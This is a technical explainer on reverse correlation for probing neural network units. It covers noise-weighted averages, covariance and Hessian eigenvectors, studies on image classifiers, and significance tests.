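Noise can enter a network at the input or at a later layer, and the recovered filter is a direction in the space where the noise enters. For an image network, pixel noise gives a filter viewable as an image. But a deep unit is less likely to have a single filter in pixel space, because there are nonlinear layers between the pixels and the unit.

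Larger pixels can make the noise more effective. If an investigator fills a 28-by-28 image with 4-by-4 blocks of constant brightness, each image contains 49 independent numbers instead of 784, and the mean of each block has a standard deviation of σ instead of σ/4. However, the experiment can recover only the sum of the filter's weights within each block, so a filter made of fine stripes could go undetected because its weights could cancel. Schwartz and colleagues explain that an experiment can describe a response only within the space that its stimuli span.

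Language models take tokens, which are words or parts of words, and convert each token into a vector called its embedding. Random tokens do not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because the input at each position can be only one of a fixed list of vectors, and the mirror image of one embedding is almost never another embedding. The distribution also has no density, so the score-function correction cannot be used.

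An investigator can still compute the mean activation for each token at each position. This mean describes the token's average effect, but it need not be proportional to the unit's filter. As with ±1 noise, the error should be small if many tokens each contribute a little. It can be large if the unit detects one particular word, because a single token then determines the response.

Replacing the embeddings with Gaussian noise restores the conditions of the theorem, because the unit is then a function of continuous vectors. But hardly any of these vectors correspond to a real token, so the unit's behaviour on them may have little to do with its behaviour on text.

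Noise in a hidden layer can be closer to what the unit normally receives. The investigator runs real data through the network, records the layer's activations, and calculates their mean μ and covariance C. Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance then replaces the activations, and the rest of the network runs as usual. Stein's lemma gives

C⁻¹E[f(x)(x − μ)] = E[∇f(x)].

When the noise is added to the activations of an intermediate layer, fewer layers separate it from the unit, so it is more plausible that a single filter describes the unit's response. But the filter is harder to interpret because it is a direction in activation space, and the investigator still has to work out what that direction represents. In a language model, the investigator must also decide what to put at the other positions in the text, since the unit may depend on them. If those positions hold a real text,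 the result may apply only to that text.

Matching the mean and covariance doesn't make the noise realistic. Suppose one component of the layer equals 10 on 1% of real inputs and 0 on the rest, which gives it a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1. Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation is negative 46% of the time, although the real component never is. The noise exceeds 5 less than once in two million samples, so a later unit that turns on only when this component exceeds 5 would almost never respond to the noise, even though it responds to 1% of real inputs.

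Many language models normalise an activation vector by rescaling it to a fixed length before the next layer uses it. Rescaled white noise is spread evenly over a sphere, which is still a spherically symmetric distribution, so the average still identifies the unit's feature. But making the noise stronger has almost no effect, because the rescaling cancels the increase.

### Natural inputs and structured noise

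Schwartz and colleagues note that natural inputs often drive neurons in higher visual areas better than noise does, and that they reveal bursts of spikes that are less frequent under white noise.

The guarantee is lost with natural inputs because, as Paninski observes, they tend to lack the required symmetry, even after a correction for their correlations. The corrected average still equals the coefficients of a least-squares regression of the activations on the inputs, but for a nonlinear unit these coefficients may not point along the filter. The estimate can converge to a wrong answer, so agreement between two halves of the data does not rule out this error. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* proposes avoiding the Gaussian requirement by searching for the directions that carry the most information about the response.

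Experiments on the visual cortex of cats suggest that the choice between noise and natural images matters more for some cells than for others. In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) compared simple cells, which are roughly described by one filter, with complex cells, which respond to an edge whether it goes from light to dark or from dark to light. They estimated each cell's preferred features from its responses to natural images. For every natural image, they built a random image with the same overall contrast and the same output from one or both of the cell's filters. If those filters determined the cell's response, the cell should have responded equally to both images.

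Felsen and colleagues found that the 14 complex cells in the matched comparison were markedly more sensitive to their preferred features in natural images than in random ones, while the 14 simple cells showed no significant difference. Because natural images can bias the estimated features, they repeated the comparison on ten other complex cells, using features chosen from responses to striped patterns, and sensitivity was again higher in natural images. A complex cell's response therefore depends on something in the rest of the image that its recovered filters don't capture.

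Felsen and colleagues traced the increased sensitivity to the phases of natural images, which determine how their light and dark waves line up to form edges and other structures. The power spectrum, which gives the amount of contrast at each scale, did not explain it. Covariance-matched noise reproduces the power spectrum but has random phases, so an experiment using it could have missed the effect entirely. Experiments with this noise may also miss such effects in artificial units that depend on how edges fit together.

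Some structured inputs keep the Gaussian guarantee. *Features and dimensions* points out that an experimenter can make complex stimuli from nonlinear functions of hidden Gaussian variables. For example, a program could draw Gaussian random numbers and use them to control the shapes and lighting in an image. The experimenter then averages these numbers, weighted by the unit's activation, instead of the pixels. If the activation depends on one linear combination of the numbers, the average recovers it. The result describes the image generator and the unit together, and it is useful only if the numbers have a clear meaning.

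Another option is to add Gaussian noise to a real input x₀ and average the noise instead of the whole input. A unit with one filter w still gives an average along w, because the real input only shifts the filter output by w·x₀. This can make a rarely active unit easier to study. A unit with a threshold of 4 hardly ever turns on under white noise of unit variance, but it is on half the time when the noise is added to an input with a filter output of 4. Repeating the experiment around several inputs also tests the one-filter model. If the averages lie along different lines and sampling error can't explain the difference, the unit must depend on more than one direction.

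## What tests on image networks found

Borji and Lin presented the first broad test of reverse correlation on trained image classifiers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. They used four standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Their networks are small or old by current standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but few later studies have tried the method on as many networks. Borji and Lin averaged noise images by the class the network assigned to each image and, separately, by the activation of a single unit.

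### Templates for whole classes

Psychophysicists call noise averaged by class a classification image. Ahumada introduced the technique to the study of human vision in 1996. In a typical experiment, a person sees one of two faint patterns in noise and says which it is. The experimenter averages the noise separately for each answer and subtracts one average from the other. The difference shows where extra brightness made the person more likely to give one of the answers.

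Borji and Lin repeated this experiment with networks trained to tell 1 from 7 or 5 from 6, using about ten million mixtures of digits and noise. The resulting image became fainter as the share of noise rose, but it kept its shape even when the inputs contained no digit.

Borji and Lin then tested a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters, called kernels, at every position in the image. The network recognises all ten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They fed it a million white-noise images and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. It classified most of the noise as 8. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits. When Borji and Lin fed the ten averages back into the network, it classified all of them correctly except the 8, which it classified as a 2.

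A class average is the activation-weighted average of a unit that outputs 1 when the network chooses that class and 0 otherwise, divided by the fraction of noise images in the class. Such a unit seldom has a single filter. Even logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels per class and picks the highest, chooses the digit 3 only if the sum for 3 is higher than the other nine. That choice can depend on nine directions in the input, which the average mixes together.

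Borji and Lin measured how much information the averages carry by using them as templates to classify test images. They took the dot product of each image with each of the ten templates and chose the class whose template gave the largest result.

| Templates | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| White noise averaged by a convolutional network's choices | 25.8% | 23.7% |
| Structured (Gabor) noise averaged in the same way | 35.5% | 21.7% |
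| White noise averaged by logistic regression's choices | 47.6% | not reported |
| Mean images of each class | 63.1% | 28.7% |
| Logistic regression's own weights | 83.8% | not reported |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the templates carry some information about the classes. But those from the convolutional network leave out most of what the network does. The small number of templates doesn't fully explain this, since logistic regression also uses ten, with an offset for each, and is 92.5% accurate on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the noise templates do nearly as well as the mean images, but neither set is accurate.

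Comparing raw dot products may also lower the scores. Each pixel of a template averaged from n noise images has a random error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A rarely chosen class therefore has a template with large random entries, which can produce the largest dot product for an image from another class.

Borji and Lin suggest that convolutional networks may extract features in the same way as human vision, because the networks' MNIST templates look like digits. Templates from logistic regression, a fully connected network and a recurrent network did not look like digits. But the logistic regression templates classified digits almost twice as accurately as the convolutional network's, so a template's appearance is a poor guide to the information in it. The convolutional network's templates on CIFAR-10 did not resemble their classes either. Networks and people also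 appear to respond differently to this kind of noise. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, found that popular image networks are unusually susceptible to white noise compared with people, and less impaired by spatially correlated noise.

Another experiment shows that the templates describe the network's behaviour on noise better than on digits. Borji and Lin mixed each template with other images, giving the template 80% of the weight. The network assigned the mixture to the template's class 67% of the time when the rest was noise, but only 21% of the time when the rest was a real digit.

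### Structured noise and empty classes

White noise seldom resembles training images, so Borji and Lin also tried noise with some structure. They described each MNIST training image as a sum of 960 Gabor patterns, which are small striped patches that fade towards their edges. They reduced the 960 weights to 250 components that kept 96.1% of the variance, then drew random values for those components to make new images. This raised the accuracy of the MNIST templates from 25.8% to 35.5%, but the equivalent procedure slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, the templates from structured noise reached 41.2% accuracy.

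Image generators trained on MNIST just long enough to produce faint digit shapes further reduced the number of images needed. About 100 generated images were enough to produce recognisable templates, compared with about 10,000 white-noise images.

Templates made from a generator's images are harder to interpret than those made from white noise. If a generator produces faint 3s and a network recognises them as 3s, their average will look like a 3 whatever features the network uses. Some of the template's structure comes from the generator, and the template alone does not show how much. White noise has no such structure, so any systematic pattern in its class averages must come from the network.

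Structured noise also produced too few images for some classes. Of a million structured noise images, the Fashion-MNIST network classified 484,047 as bags and three as sandals, so the average of the sandal images is almost entirely random error.

The problem was much worse on ImageNet. Borji and Lin used a million images of the structured noise they had made from CIFAR-10, and tested seven networks that other researchers had trained. ResNet152, a 152-layer network, assigned no noise image to 564 of the 1,000 classes. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet each put all million images into a single class. Templates from ResNet152 classified 90 of the 50,000 test images correctly, compared with 50 expected from guessing. Templates from the other six networks classified between 37 and 76 correctly.

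These results are too weak to show that the templates capture anything useful about how the networks classify photographs. The test was also hard for the method because the noise images were 32 by 32 pixels, while the networks were trained on images of 224 by 224. Borji and Lin chose the smaller size to save computation and expected better results from full-size noise or more samples.

### Finding a planted patch

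The class averages were more useful for finding a feature planted by the experimenters. Borji and Lin put a small x-shaped patch in the top-left corner of half the zeros in the MNIST training set and relabelled those images as 1. The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly, but it classified every zero with the patch as a 1. The averages from white noise showed a strong spot at the patch's location. The method also revealed a c-shaped patch on 8s relabelled as 9s, and an H-shaped patch on CIFAR-10 birds relabelled as cats.

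In a comparison test, averaging the gradient of the network's error over the training images also revealed the patch, but only faintly. This is probably because a well-trained network makes few errors on its training images, so the gradient is close to zero for most of them. The gradient need not be small for noise images, many of which lie near the boundary between two classes, where a small change in the patch region can alter the decision.

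This is the study's best evidence for a practical use, because the experimenters knew the right answer in advance. But they judged the averages by eye and did not report how often a clean network would produce a similar spot. Each of the three patches also had a fixed position. A patch that appeared at random positions would be spread thinly across the average and might be invisible.

### Noise added to a face

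Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) avoided some of the difficulties with pure noise by adding noise to a real image in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*. They started with a face midway between the average male and the average female face, and added each of 20,000 noise patterns to it. The patterns were made of striped waves at five scales. Two networks classified the resulting images as male or female. Sixteen people did the same task with 1,000 noisy faces each.

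VGG-Face had originally been trained to identify individual people, and its classification image had a correlation of 0.73 with that of the human observers. The correlation was 0.87 at the coarsest scale and fell to 0.11 at the finest. AlexNet had originally been trained to categorize objects, and its classification image had a correlation of −0.04 with the human one. A third network, which had the same architecture as VGG-Face but was trained to categorize objects, as AlexNet was, also differed greatly from people. This suggests that training matters more than architecture here.

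Song and colleagues also applied each classification image as a template to 26,902 real faces. The template from VGG-Face separated the average scores of male and female faces by 1.62 standard deviations, and the human template by 1.58. AlexNet's template separated them by only 0.35, and in the wrong direction.

They conclude that AlexNet uses completely different information from people, but their results also fit another explanation. AlexNet's classification image may describe how it responds to noise around one particular face, while its decisions about other faces depend on features that the average misses. AlexNet classified 89.3% of real faces correctly, which a template that points weakly the wrong way cannot account for. Repeating the experiment around several faces would help to distinguish the two explanations.

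### Averages for single units

Borji and Lin fed a million random images to networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and computed a spike-triggered average from each unit's activations. They found that the filters recovered for the first layer were "exactly the same" as the trained kernels.

The theory predicts this match, because a first-layer unit has exactly one filter, its kernel. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours contains only 27 numbers, so with a million samples of Gaussian white noise, the average for a ReLU unit with no threshold should have a cosine similarity above 0.9999 with the kernel. The match is mainly useful as a check that the software works.

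No equivalent comparison is possible in deeper layers. Each second-layer kernel in the MNIST network has 500 weights, which combine the outputs of 20 first-layer kernels at 25 positions. A second-layer unit depends on a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, so its average is an image of 196 pixel values. A difference between the weights and this image would not be an error, because the weights apply to first-layer outputs rather than to pixels.

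Stein's lemma does show what the picture contains. Suppose a second-layer unit adds up the outputs of first-layer ReLU units, with filters kⱼ and second-layer weights vⱼ. Before its own activation function, its average under Gaussian white noise is

a = σ² Σⱼ vⱼ P(unit j is on) kⱼ.

The average is therefore a blend of first-layer filters. If those filters look like edges, the blend may well look like an edge too, even if the unit's response depends on many directions. Borji and Lin note that their recovered filters contain oriented edges and resemble those from other visualisation techniques, but this doesn't establish that a deep unit detects one edge.

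A clear picture can reflect only a very small part of a unit's response. For example, a unit might compute |k₁·x| + 0.1·max(0, k₂·x), where the two filters have length 1 and are at right angles. The first term contributes nothing to the average because it responds equally to x and −x. Under noise of unit variance, the average converges to 0.05k₂. For a 196-pixel patch and a million samples, its cosine with k₂ would be about 0.99, so the picture would be almost free of noise. Yet the k₂ term produces less than 1% of the variance in the unit's activation. Borji and Lin did not report response curves or test how well the averages predict the activations of deep units, so their pictures could include cases like this.

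Some filters in the CIFAR-10 network were inactive, or "dead", with the ReLU activation function, so the researchers replaced it with tanh in the convolutional layers. Tanh gives a nonzero output for almost every input, which solves the problem of inactive units, but it also changes the function that the experiment measures. If the network is retrained with tanh, it may learn different features. Without retraining, deeper units receive negative activations that they never received during training. A less invasive option is to keep the network unchanged and record each unit's value just before its own ReLU, because this value varies with the input even when the unit is off.

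### How the average changes with depth

Most later applications to single units come from researchers who build networks to model the visual system and want to compare them with recordings from animals. These researchers had used the method on such models before Borji and Lin's study. In *Predictive Feedback Can Account for Biphasic Responses in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (2009), each model unit received 50,000 frames of black-and-white noise. Averaging the frames that preceded a positive activation gave similar results to weighting each frame by the size of the activation.

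The average works well in shallow models. In *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the retina to predict upcoming film frames. A linear stage feeds a single layer of spiking units, and connections within that layer supply only 5.6% of their input current. Each unit therefore behaves almost as if it had a single filter, apart from the effects of its own recent activity. The units' spike-triggered averages fell into four groups resembling the four major types of ganglion cell in the primate retina.

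The average can work for units in a second layer. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* (2023) describes a model whose second-stage units apply two rounds of filtering and nonlinearity, and many of their averages were still Gabor-like. Tests with moving stripes supported these averages. The units' responses typically peaked when the stripes lined up with the recovered filter and fell to zero when they were out of step, which would not happen if the units responded equally to light and dark stripes.

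*Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway* (2026) found a different pattern when it used Gaussian noise on three successive groups of units. Averages generally had clear stripes in the first group but little spatial structure in the higher groups. The study attributes the result in the higher groups to responses like those of complex cells, which the average estimates poorly.

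This comparison is more informative about deep units than Borji and Lin's pictures because it applies the same method at different levels of one network. The result also fits Chichilnisky's expectation that the one-filter model would fail more often further from the input. But an unstructured average is ambiguous, because it could also occur when a unit responds equally to a pattern and its negative, or when noise activates the unit only weakly.

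Some researchers therefore treat the layers differently from the start. *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex* (2025) used the average for units in both layers of a model and added a covariance analysis of the second layer to look for further directions. The inputs were 128,000 white-noise images with the same overall pixel mean and standard deviation as a set of natural images. *Motion detection based on recurrent network dynamics* (2014) also used the average, probing a recurrent network with two million noise stimuli, but it calls the linear-nonlinear model that the method assumes "a considerable oversimplification" of that network.

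### Repeating the average to find a preferred image

*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) applied reverse correlation to units in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet. Some of these units responded more to faces than to other objects even when the network's weights were random. To find what the units responded to most, Baek and colleagues showed the network 2,500 images, each with a bright or dark blob at a random position, and summed the images, weighting each by the unit's response. They then added new blobs to the resulting picture and repeated the procedure for 100 rounds.

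The final pictures for face-selective units had face-like arrangements of light and dark. Their average correlation with photographs of faces was higher than that of the pictures for units selective for hands, horns, flowers or chairs, although the smallest difference was slight. In networks that Baek and colleagues trained on images including faces, the pictures were clearly face-like. Training on images with few faces disrupted the face-like arrangement.

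Repeating the procedure turns it into a search for one image that excites the unit strongly. With small Gaussian noise, the response-weighted average of the noise around an image is proportional to the unit's average gradient there, so adding that average to the image is a step towards a stronger response. The repeated procedure works similarly with Gaussian-shaped blobs, although they are not Gaussian noise. The resulting image would reveal the filter of a unit that has only one. If the unit has several filters, the search can end at one of many effective images, and it does not show how many directions affect the unit's response.

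The blob method's final pictures excited the units only slightly more than photographs of faces did. A second method, which used an image generator and a genetic algorithm, produced images that excited them much more. The rank-biserial correlation was 0.16 for the blob method and 0.76 for the generator. This measure is 0 when two sets of responses do not differ in rank and 1 when every response in one set exceeds every response in the other.

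### Sound and language

Few studies have applied reverse correlation to networks outside vision. Researchers have used it to find which parts of a sound lead a classifier to label it as speech or music, and which features of brain recordings lead another to identify a stage of sleep. But those classifiers were not neural networks, and the results were averages for whole classes, so they provide no evidence about deep units. No published study appears to have tested random-noise averaging on individual units in a modern language model. The results from image networks may not carry over, because noise in a language model has to enter through embeddings or hidden activations instead of pixels.

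### An early covariance analysis

Covariance analysis can find directions that the average misses. Borji and Lin left it to future work, but Richert, Fisher and colleagues (2016) had already used it on an artificial network in *Fundamental principles of cortical computation*. Their network learned from nature documentaries, and each part of it had two layers. First-layer units, called simple cells, learned image features such as edges. Second-layer units, called complex cells, learned to predict the simple cells' next activations. Because objects move between frames, many complex cells came to respond to the same edge at several positions.

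Richert and colleagues showed the lowest-level complex cells 500,000 random colour frames of 10 by 10 pixels, and compared the variance of the frames that activated each cell with that of all frames. Each of the four cells they presented had several directions that increased its response and several that suppressed it. A cell's excitatory directions generally shared an orientation or colour preference but differed in the position and width of their stripes. In one cell, a single excitatory direction was much stronger than the others.

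The network's weights support this interpretation. For many complex cells, the simple cells with the largest weights had the same orientation but different stripe positions. The response of a cell that pools such features depends on more than one direction, so a single average could not describe it.

The analysis covers only four examples, so it does not show how common such units are. Richert and colleagues also did not remove the average before the covariance analysis. A unit with only one filter and a ReLU can produce one strong excitatory direction, so averaging might also have revealed the dominant direction in the one cell. The additional directions are better evidence that these units have several filters.

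## Finding several directions from the covariance

The activation-weighted average gives at most one direction of a unit's relevant subspace. Let z₁ = u₁·x and z₂ = u₂·x be the outputs of two orthogonal filters of length 1. When the input x is white noise of variance 1, the average for a unit that computes max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂) points midway between the filters, and the average for a unit that computes z₁² + z₂² is zero.

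A blend of several filters can look like a single feature. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron with four filters at different orientations. The neuron set negative filter outputs to zero, squared the rest and added the results. The average looked like a spot with a contrasting surround and had no clear orientation, so someone who saw only the average would probably conclude that the neuron detects spots.

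The missing directions affect the spread of the inputs that excite a unit. Inputs that strongly excite z₁² + z₂² have large positive or large negative values of z₁ or z₂. Their mean is still zero, but their variance along u₁ and u₂ is larger than that of the noise. For an artificial unit, the activation-weighted second moment measures this change:

M = E[f(x)(xxᵀ − I)].

Here xxᵀ is the D-by-D matrix of all products xᵢxⱼ, and I is the identity matrix, which is the mean of xxᵀ under the noise. For any direction v of length 1, vᵀMv equals E[f(x)((v·x)² − 1)]. This number is positive if the unit tends to be more active when the input lies far from zero along v, in either direction. M multiplies each of its eigenvectors by a number, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is not zero, the input's component along that eigenvector affects the unit's response.

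### The second-order lemma

Applying Stein's lemma twice relates M to the unit's second derivatives. For a single component of noise with unit variance, the lemma is E[h(x)xᵢ] = E[∂h/∂xᵢ], where h is a smooth function that does not grow too fast. Choose h(x) = f(x)xⱼ. The product rule then gives

E[f(x)xᵢxⱼ] = E[xⱼ ∂f/∂xᵢ] + δᵢⱼE[f(x)],

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. A second application of the lemma, this time to ∂f/∂xᵢ, turns the first term on the right into E[∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ]. Moving the last term to the left side gives

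E[f(x)(xxᵀ − I)] = E[∇²f(x)],

where ∇²f is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. As *Second order Stein* (2018) explains, each repetition of the formula naturally brings in a higher derivative. M therefore measures a unit's mean curvature, just as the average measures its mean slope.

For a unit with K filters, write f(x) = g(Wᵀx), where the K columns of W are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the relevant subspace. By the chain rule,

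M = W E[∇²g(z)] Wᵀ, with z = Wᵀx.

If v is orthogonal to every filter, Wᵀv is zero and so is Mv. Multiplying any vector by M gives a combination of the columns of W. M therefore has at most K nonzero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors all lie in the relevant subspace.

Statisticians call this method principal Hessian directions. The *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) credits it to Li in 1992 and states that it finds the whole subspace provided that the K-by-K matrix E[∇²g(z)] has no zero eigenvalue. Many units do not meet this condition. The average often gives the missing direction, but some directions affect neither the average nor M.

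M can be estimated even if the unit is not smooth. The second derivative of max(0, z) is zero except at the kink, so averaging the Hessians that a network's software returns would give zero. But the slope jumps by 1 at the kink, where the noise density is 0.40, so the correct eigenvalue is 0.40. Sampling E[f(x)(xxᵀ − I)] gives this value.

Yang and colleagues show the benefit of the second-order lemma with phase retrieval, the problem of finding a filter w from measurements of (w·x)². The average is zero, but M equals 2wwᵀ, so w is its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue. The sign of w remains unknown because w and −w give identical measurements.

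### Comparison with the spike-triggered covariance

Physiologists usually compute the covariance of the stimuli that preceded spikes and subtract the covariance of all stimuli. If r = E[f(x)] is the mean response and a is the activation-weighted average, this difference is

ΔC = M/r − aaᵀ/r².

Dividing by r turns the responses into weights that sum to 1. The second term appears because a covariance measures spread around the mean of the selected stimuli instead of around zero. Like M, ΔC has at most K nonzero eigenvalues under Gaussian white noise, because a also lies in the relevant subspace.

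ΔC is easy to interpret for spike counts. An eigenvalue of −0.5 means that the stimuli before spikes have half the normal variance along its eigenvector. Like the spike-triggered average, ΔC is less suitable for artificial units because it divides by the mean response. Adding a constant to the activations also changes ΔC but not M.

The two matrices can even have eigenvalues of opposite sign for the same direction. For max(0, z), M has an eigenvalue of 0.40 along the filter, because the unit's mean curvature is positive. The corresponding eigenvalue of ΔC is −0.57, because the active inputs all lie on one side of zero and so vary less around their own mean than the full set of inputs does. Samengo and Gollisch therefore advise against using the sign of an eigenvalue of ΔC to classify a direction as excitatory or suppressive unless the direction is perpendicular to the average.

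### A proof with mirror images

Samengo and Gollisch prove the result about irrelevant directions without derivatives, by extending Chichilnisky's mirror-image argument. Let v be a unit vector orthogonal to all the filters. They pair each input x with its reflection x* = x − 2(v·x)v, which reverses the component along v and leaves everything else unchanged. As before, the two inputs are equally likely and produce the same response.

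Now multiply E[f(x)xxᵀ] by v. Since v·x* = −v·x, each pair contributes

f(x)[(v·x)x + (v·x*)x*] = f(x)(v·x)(x − x*) = 2f(x)(v·x)²v.

The result is a multiple of v, so v is an eigenvector. Subtracting the outer product of the average a with itself doesn't change this, because a is perpendicular to v. Every irrelevant direction is therefore an eigenvector. The sum of two irrelevant directions is also irrelevant, so it must be an eigenvector too, which is possible only if the two directions have the same eigenvalue. All irrelevant directions therefore share one eigenvalue.

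For Gaussian noise, the component along v is independent of the filter outputs, so the active inputs have the same variance along v as all the others. The shared eigenvalue is therefore 1 for the covariance of the active inputs and 0 for M and ΔC. The shared value can differ for other spherically symmetric inputs. Samengo and Gollisch simulated a neuron whose stimuli all lay on a 20-dimensional sphere. Spikes required large outputs from two filters. Because all the stimuli had the same length, those that caused spikes had smaller components along the other 18 directions, and the variance in those directions fell to about 0.8. The two relevant directions still stood out from this baseline.

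This version of the theorem is useful for language models that rescale their activation vectors to a fixed length. The baseline would usually shift much less in these models, because the shift would be spread over thousands of dimensions instead of 18.

### Worked examples

The table shows the average and both matrices for five small units when the input is white noise with unit variance. The notation abs(z) means the absolute value of z.

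| Unit | Average | Nonzero eigenvalues of M | Nonzero eigenvalues of ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂) | 0.5(u₁ + u₂) | 0.40 along u₁ and u₂ | −0.29 along u₁ + u₂, 0.50 along u₁ − u₂ |
| z₁² + z₂² | 0 | 2 along u₁ and u₂ | 1 along u₁ and u₂ |
| abs(z₁) − abs(z₂) | 0 | 0.80 along u₁, −0.80 along u₂ | undefined |
| max(z₁, z₂) | 0.5(u₁ + u₂) | 0.56 along u₁ − u₂ | −1.57 along u₁ + u₂, 1 along u₁ − u₂ |
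| exp(z₁) | 1.65u₁ | 1.65 along u₁ | none |

The unit z₁² + z₂² is the standard model of a complex cell in the visual cortex. Its response depends only on the distance of (z₁, z₂) from the origin, so rotating the two filters within their plane does not change the response. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane is likewise a valid pair of eigenvectors. When Schwartz and colleagues simulated this cell with 50,000 stimuli in 48 dimensions, two eigenvalues were clearly larger than the other 46.

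For abs(z₁) − abs(z₂), a large output of either sign from the first filter raises the activation, and a large output of either sign from the second lowers it. The positive eigenvalue therefore indicates excitation and the negative one suppression. ΔC is undefined because the mean activation is zero.

Filters can also suppress a response by dividing it. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron with one filter that increased the response and two others whose squared outputs divided it. The average recovered the first filter, and two unusually low eigenvalues identified the plane spanned by the other two filters.

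The unit max(z₁, z₂) shows why an investigator should use the average and M together. It equals (z₁ + z₂)/2 + abs(z₁ − z₂)/2. The first part is linear and has no curvature, so it appears only in the average, where it gives the direction u₁ + u₂. The second part is even, so it appears only in M, where it gives u₁ − u₂. Together, these directions span the correct plane. ΔC finds both directions here, but its eigenvalue of −1.57 implies a variance of −0.57 for the weighted inputs, which is impossible for real spikes and arises here because some activations are negative.

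ΔC does not reveal the exponential unit's direction, because weighting a normal density by exp(z) moves its mean from 0 to 1 but leaves its variance at 1. Samengo and Gollisch point out that including the average recovers such a direction. M also reveals it, because M measures spread around zero, which the shift in the mean increases.

When a unit multiplies filter outputs, an eigenvector need not be one of the filters. *Features and dimensions* describes a classic model of fly motion detection that computes s₁s₄ − s₂s₃, where each s is the output of one filter applied to a stimulus history of about 100 numbers. If the four filters u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄ are perpendicular and have length 1, the average is zero and M has eigenvalues of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The covariance recovers all four dimensions, but its eigenvectors are sums and differences such as u₁ + u₄ and u₁ − u₄. *Spectral phase transitions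 in Gaussian multi-index models* (2026) accordingly aims to estimate the subspace rather than any particular set of vectors within it.

### Combining the average and the matrix

Rust, Schwartz and others remove the component along the average from every stimulus before computing the covariance. This makes the remaining directions perpendicular to the average and easier to interpret, but it can hide a direction that affects the response only in combination with the average. For example, the unit z₁ + z₁z₂ has the average u₁. After u₁ is removed, the matrix for the remaining inputs is zero, so the analysis misses u₂. The full M has eigenvalues of 1 and −1 along u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂, so it recovers the whole plane spanned by u₁ and u₂.

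For an artificial unit, it is safer to keep the inputs unchanged and remove the linear part of the activations:

1. Draw white-noise inputs, record the activations and subtract their mean.
2. Compute the average a, and subtract a·x from each activation.
3. Multiply each remaining activation by xxᵀ − I and average the results to estimate M.
4. Find the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are too far from zero to be sampling error.
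5. Combine these eigenvectors with a to estimate the relevant subspace.

Step 2 reduces the sampling error that a strong linear response would cause in M. It does not change what M converges to, because the mean of (a·x)(xxᵀ − I) is zero for Gaussian noise.

Storing M can be a problem for large images. M has about 615,000 entries for a 784-pixel image, but about 23 billion for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which take up some 90 gigabytes at single precision. Standard algorithms can find the largest eigenvalues without storing M, because they need only products of the form Mv, which are averages of f(x)[(v·x)x − v]. But the number of samples must still be large compared with the number of dimensions.

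### Distinguishing directions from noise

Even a unit that ignores its input gives unequal eigenvalues in a finite sample. Suppose a unit is either on or off, and an investigator computes the covariance of the n inputs that turned it on. Along any direction chosen in advance, the variance will be close to 1. The eigenvectors, however, are the most extreme directions the sample contains, and in a high-dimensional space some directions look extreme by chance. The Marčenko–Pastur law, which Aljadeff and colleagues use to describe this spread, puts the eigenvalues from noise alone between

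(1 − √(D/n))² and (1 + √(D/n))².

For 784 dimensions and 10,000 equally weighted samples, this range is about 0.52 to 1.64. With 100,000 samples it narrows to between 0.83 and 1.18.

Weak directions can be hidden within this range. According to the same theory, a direction produces a separate eigenvalue only if its true variance differs from 1 by more than √(D/n), which is 0.28 for 10,000 samples. Just beyond that threshold, the eigenvector is inaccurate. A direction with a true variance of 1.4 gives an eigenvalue of about 1.67, barely outside the noise range, and the cosine between the eigenvector and the true direction is about 0.65. If the true variance is 2, the cosine is about 0.92.

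The range is wider when activations are unequal, because a few inputs dominate the sum. A single input with activation f adds an eigenvalue of roughly fD/n along its own direction, whether or not that direction affects the unit's activation. The largest activation of z₁² + z₂² among 10,000 inputs is typically about 20, or 18 after subtracting the mean. In 784 dimensions, this one input adds an eigenvalue of about 1.4, not far below the true eigenvalues of 2. Capping the largest activations reduces the problem. The capped activation still depends on the input only through the same filters, but capping changes the eigenvalues and could in principle reduce one of them to zero.

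Since the formula assumes equal weights, researchers usually estimate the noise range from the data by shuffling. They randomly reassign the activations to the inputs, recompute the matrix, and record its largest and smallest eigenvalues. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how extreme the eigenvalues can be when the response is unrelated to the input. Physiologists instead shift the whole spike train in time, which preserves patterns such as bursts. Recurrent networks require the same precaution, but simple shuffling is enough for a feed-forward unit tested on independent inputs.

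When several directions may be relevant, the test proceeds in stages. If the most extreme eigenvalue lies outside the shuffled range, the investigator accepts its eigenvector, removes that direction from all the inputs, and repeats the test in the remaining space. The test must be repeated because the range of chance eigenvalues depends on the number of dimensions. In an example from Schwartz and colleagues, the test rejected the hypotheses that there were zero or two suppressive directions and accepted the hypothesis that there were four. Aljadeff and colleagues found that the staged test and a single comparison with all the shuffled eigenvalues gave similar results.

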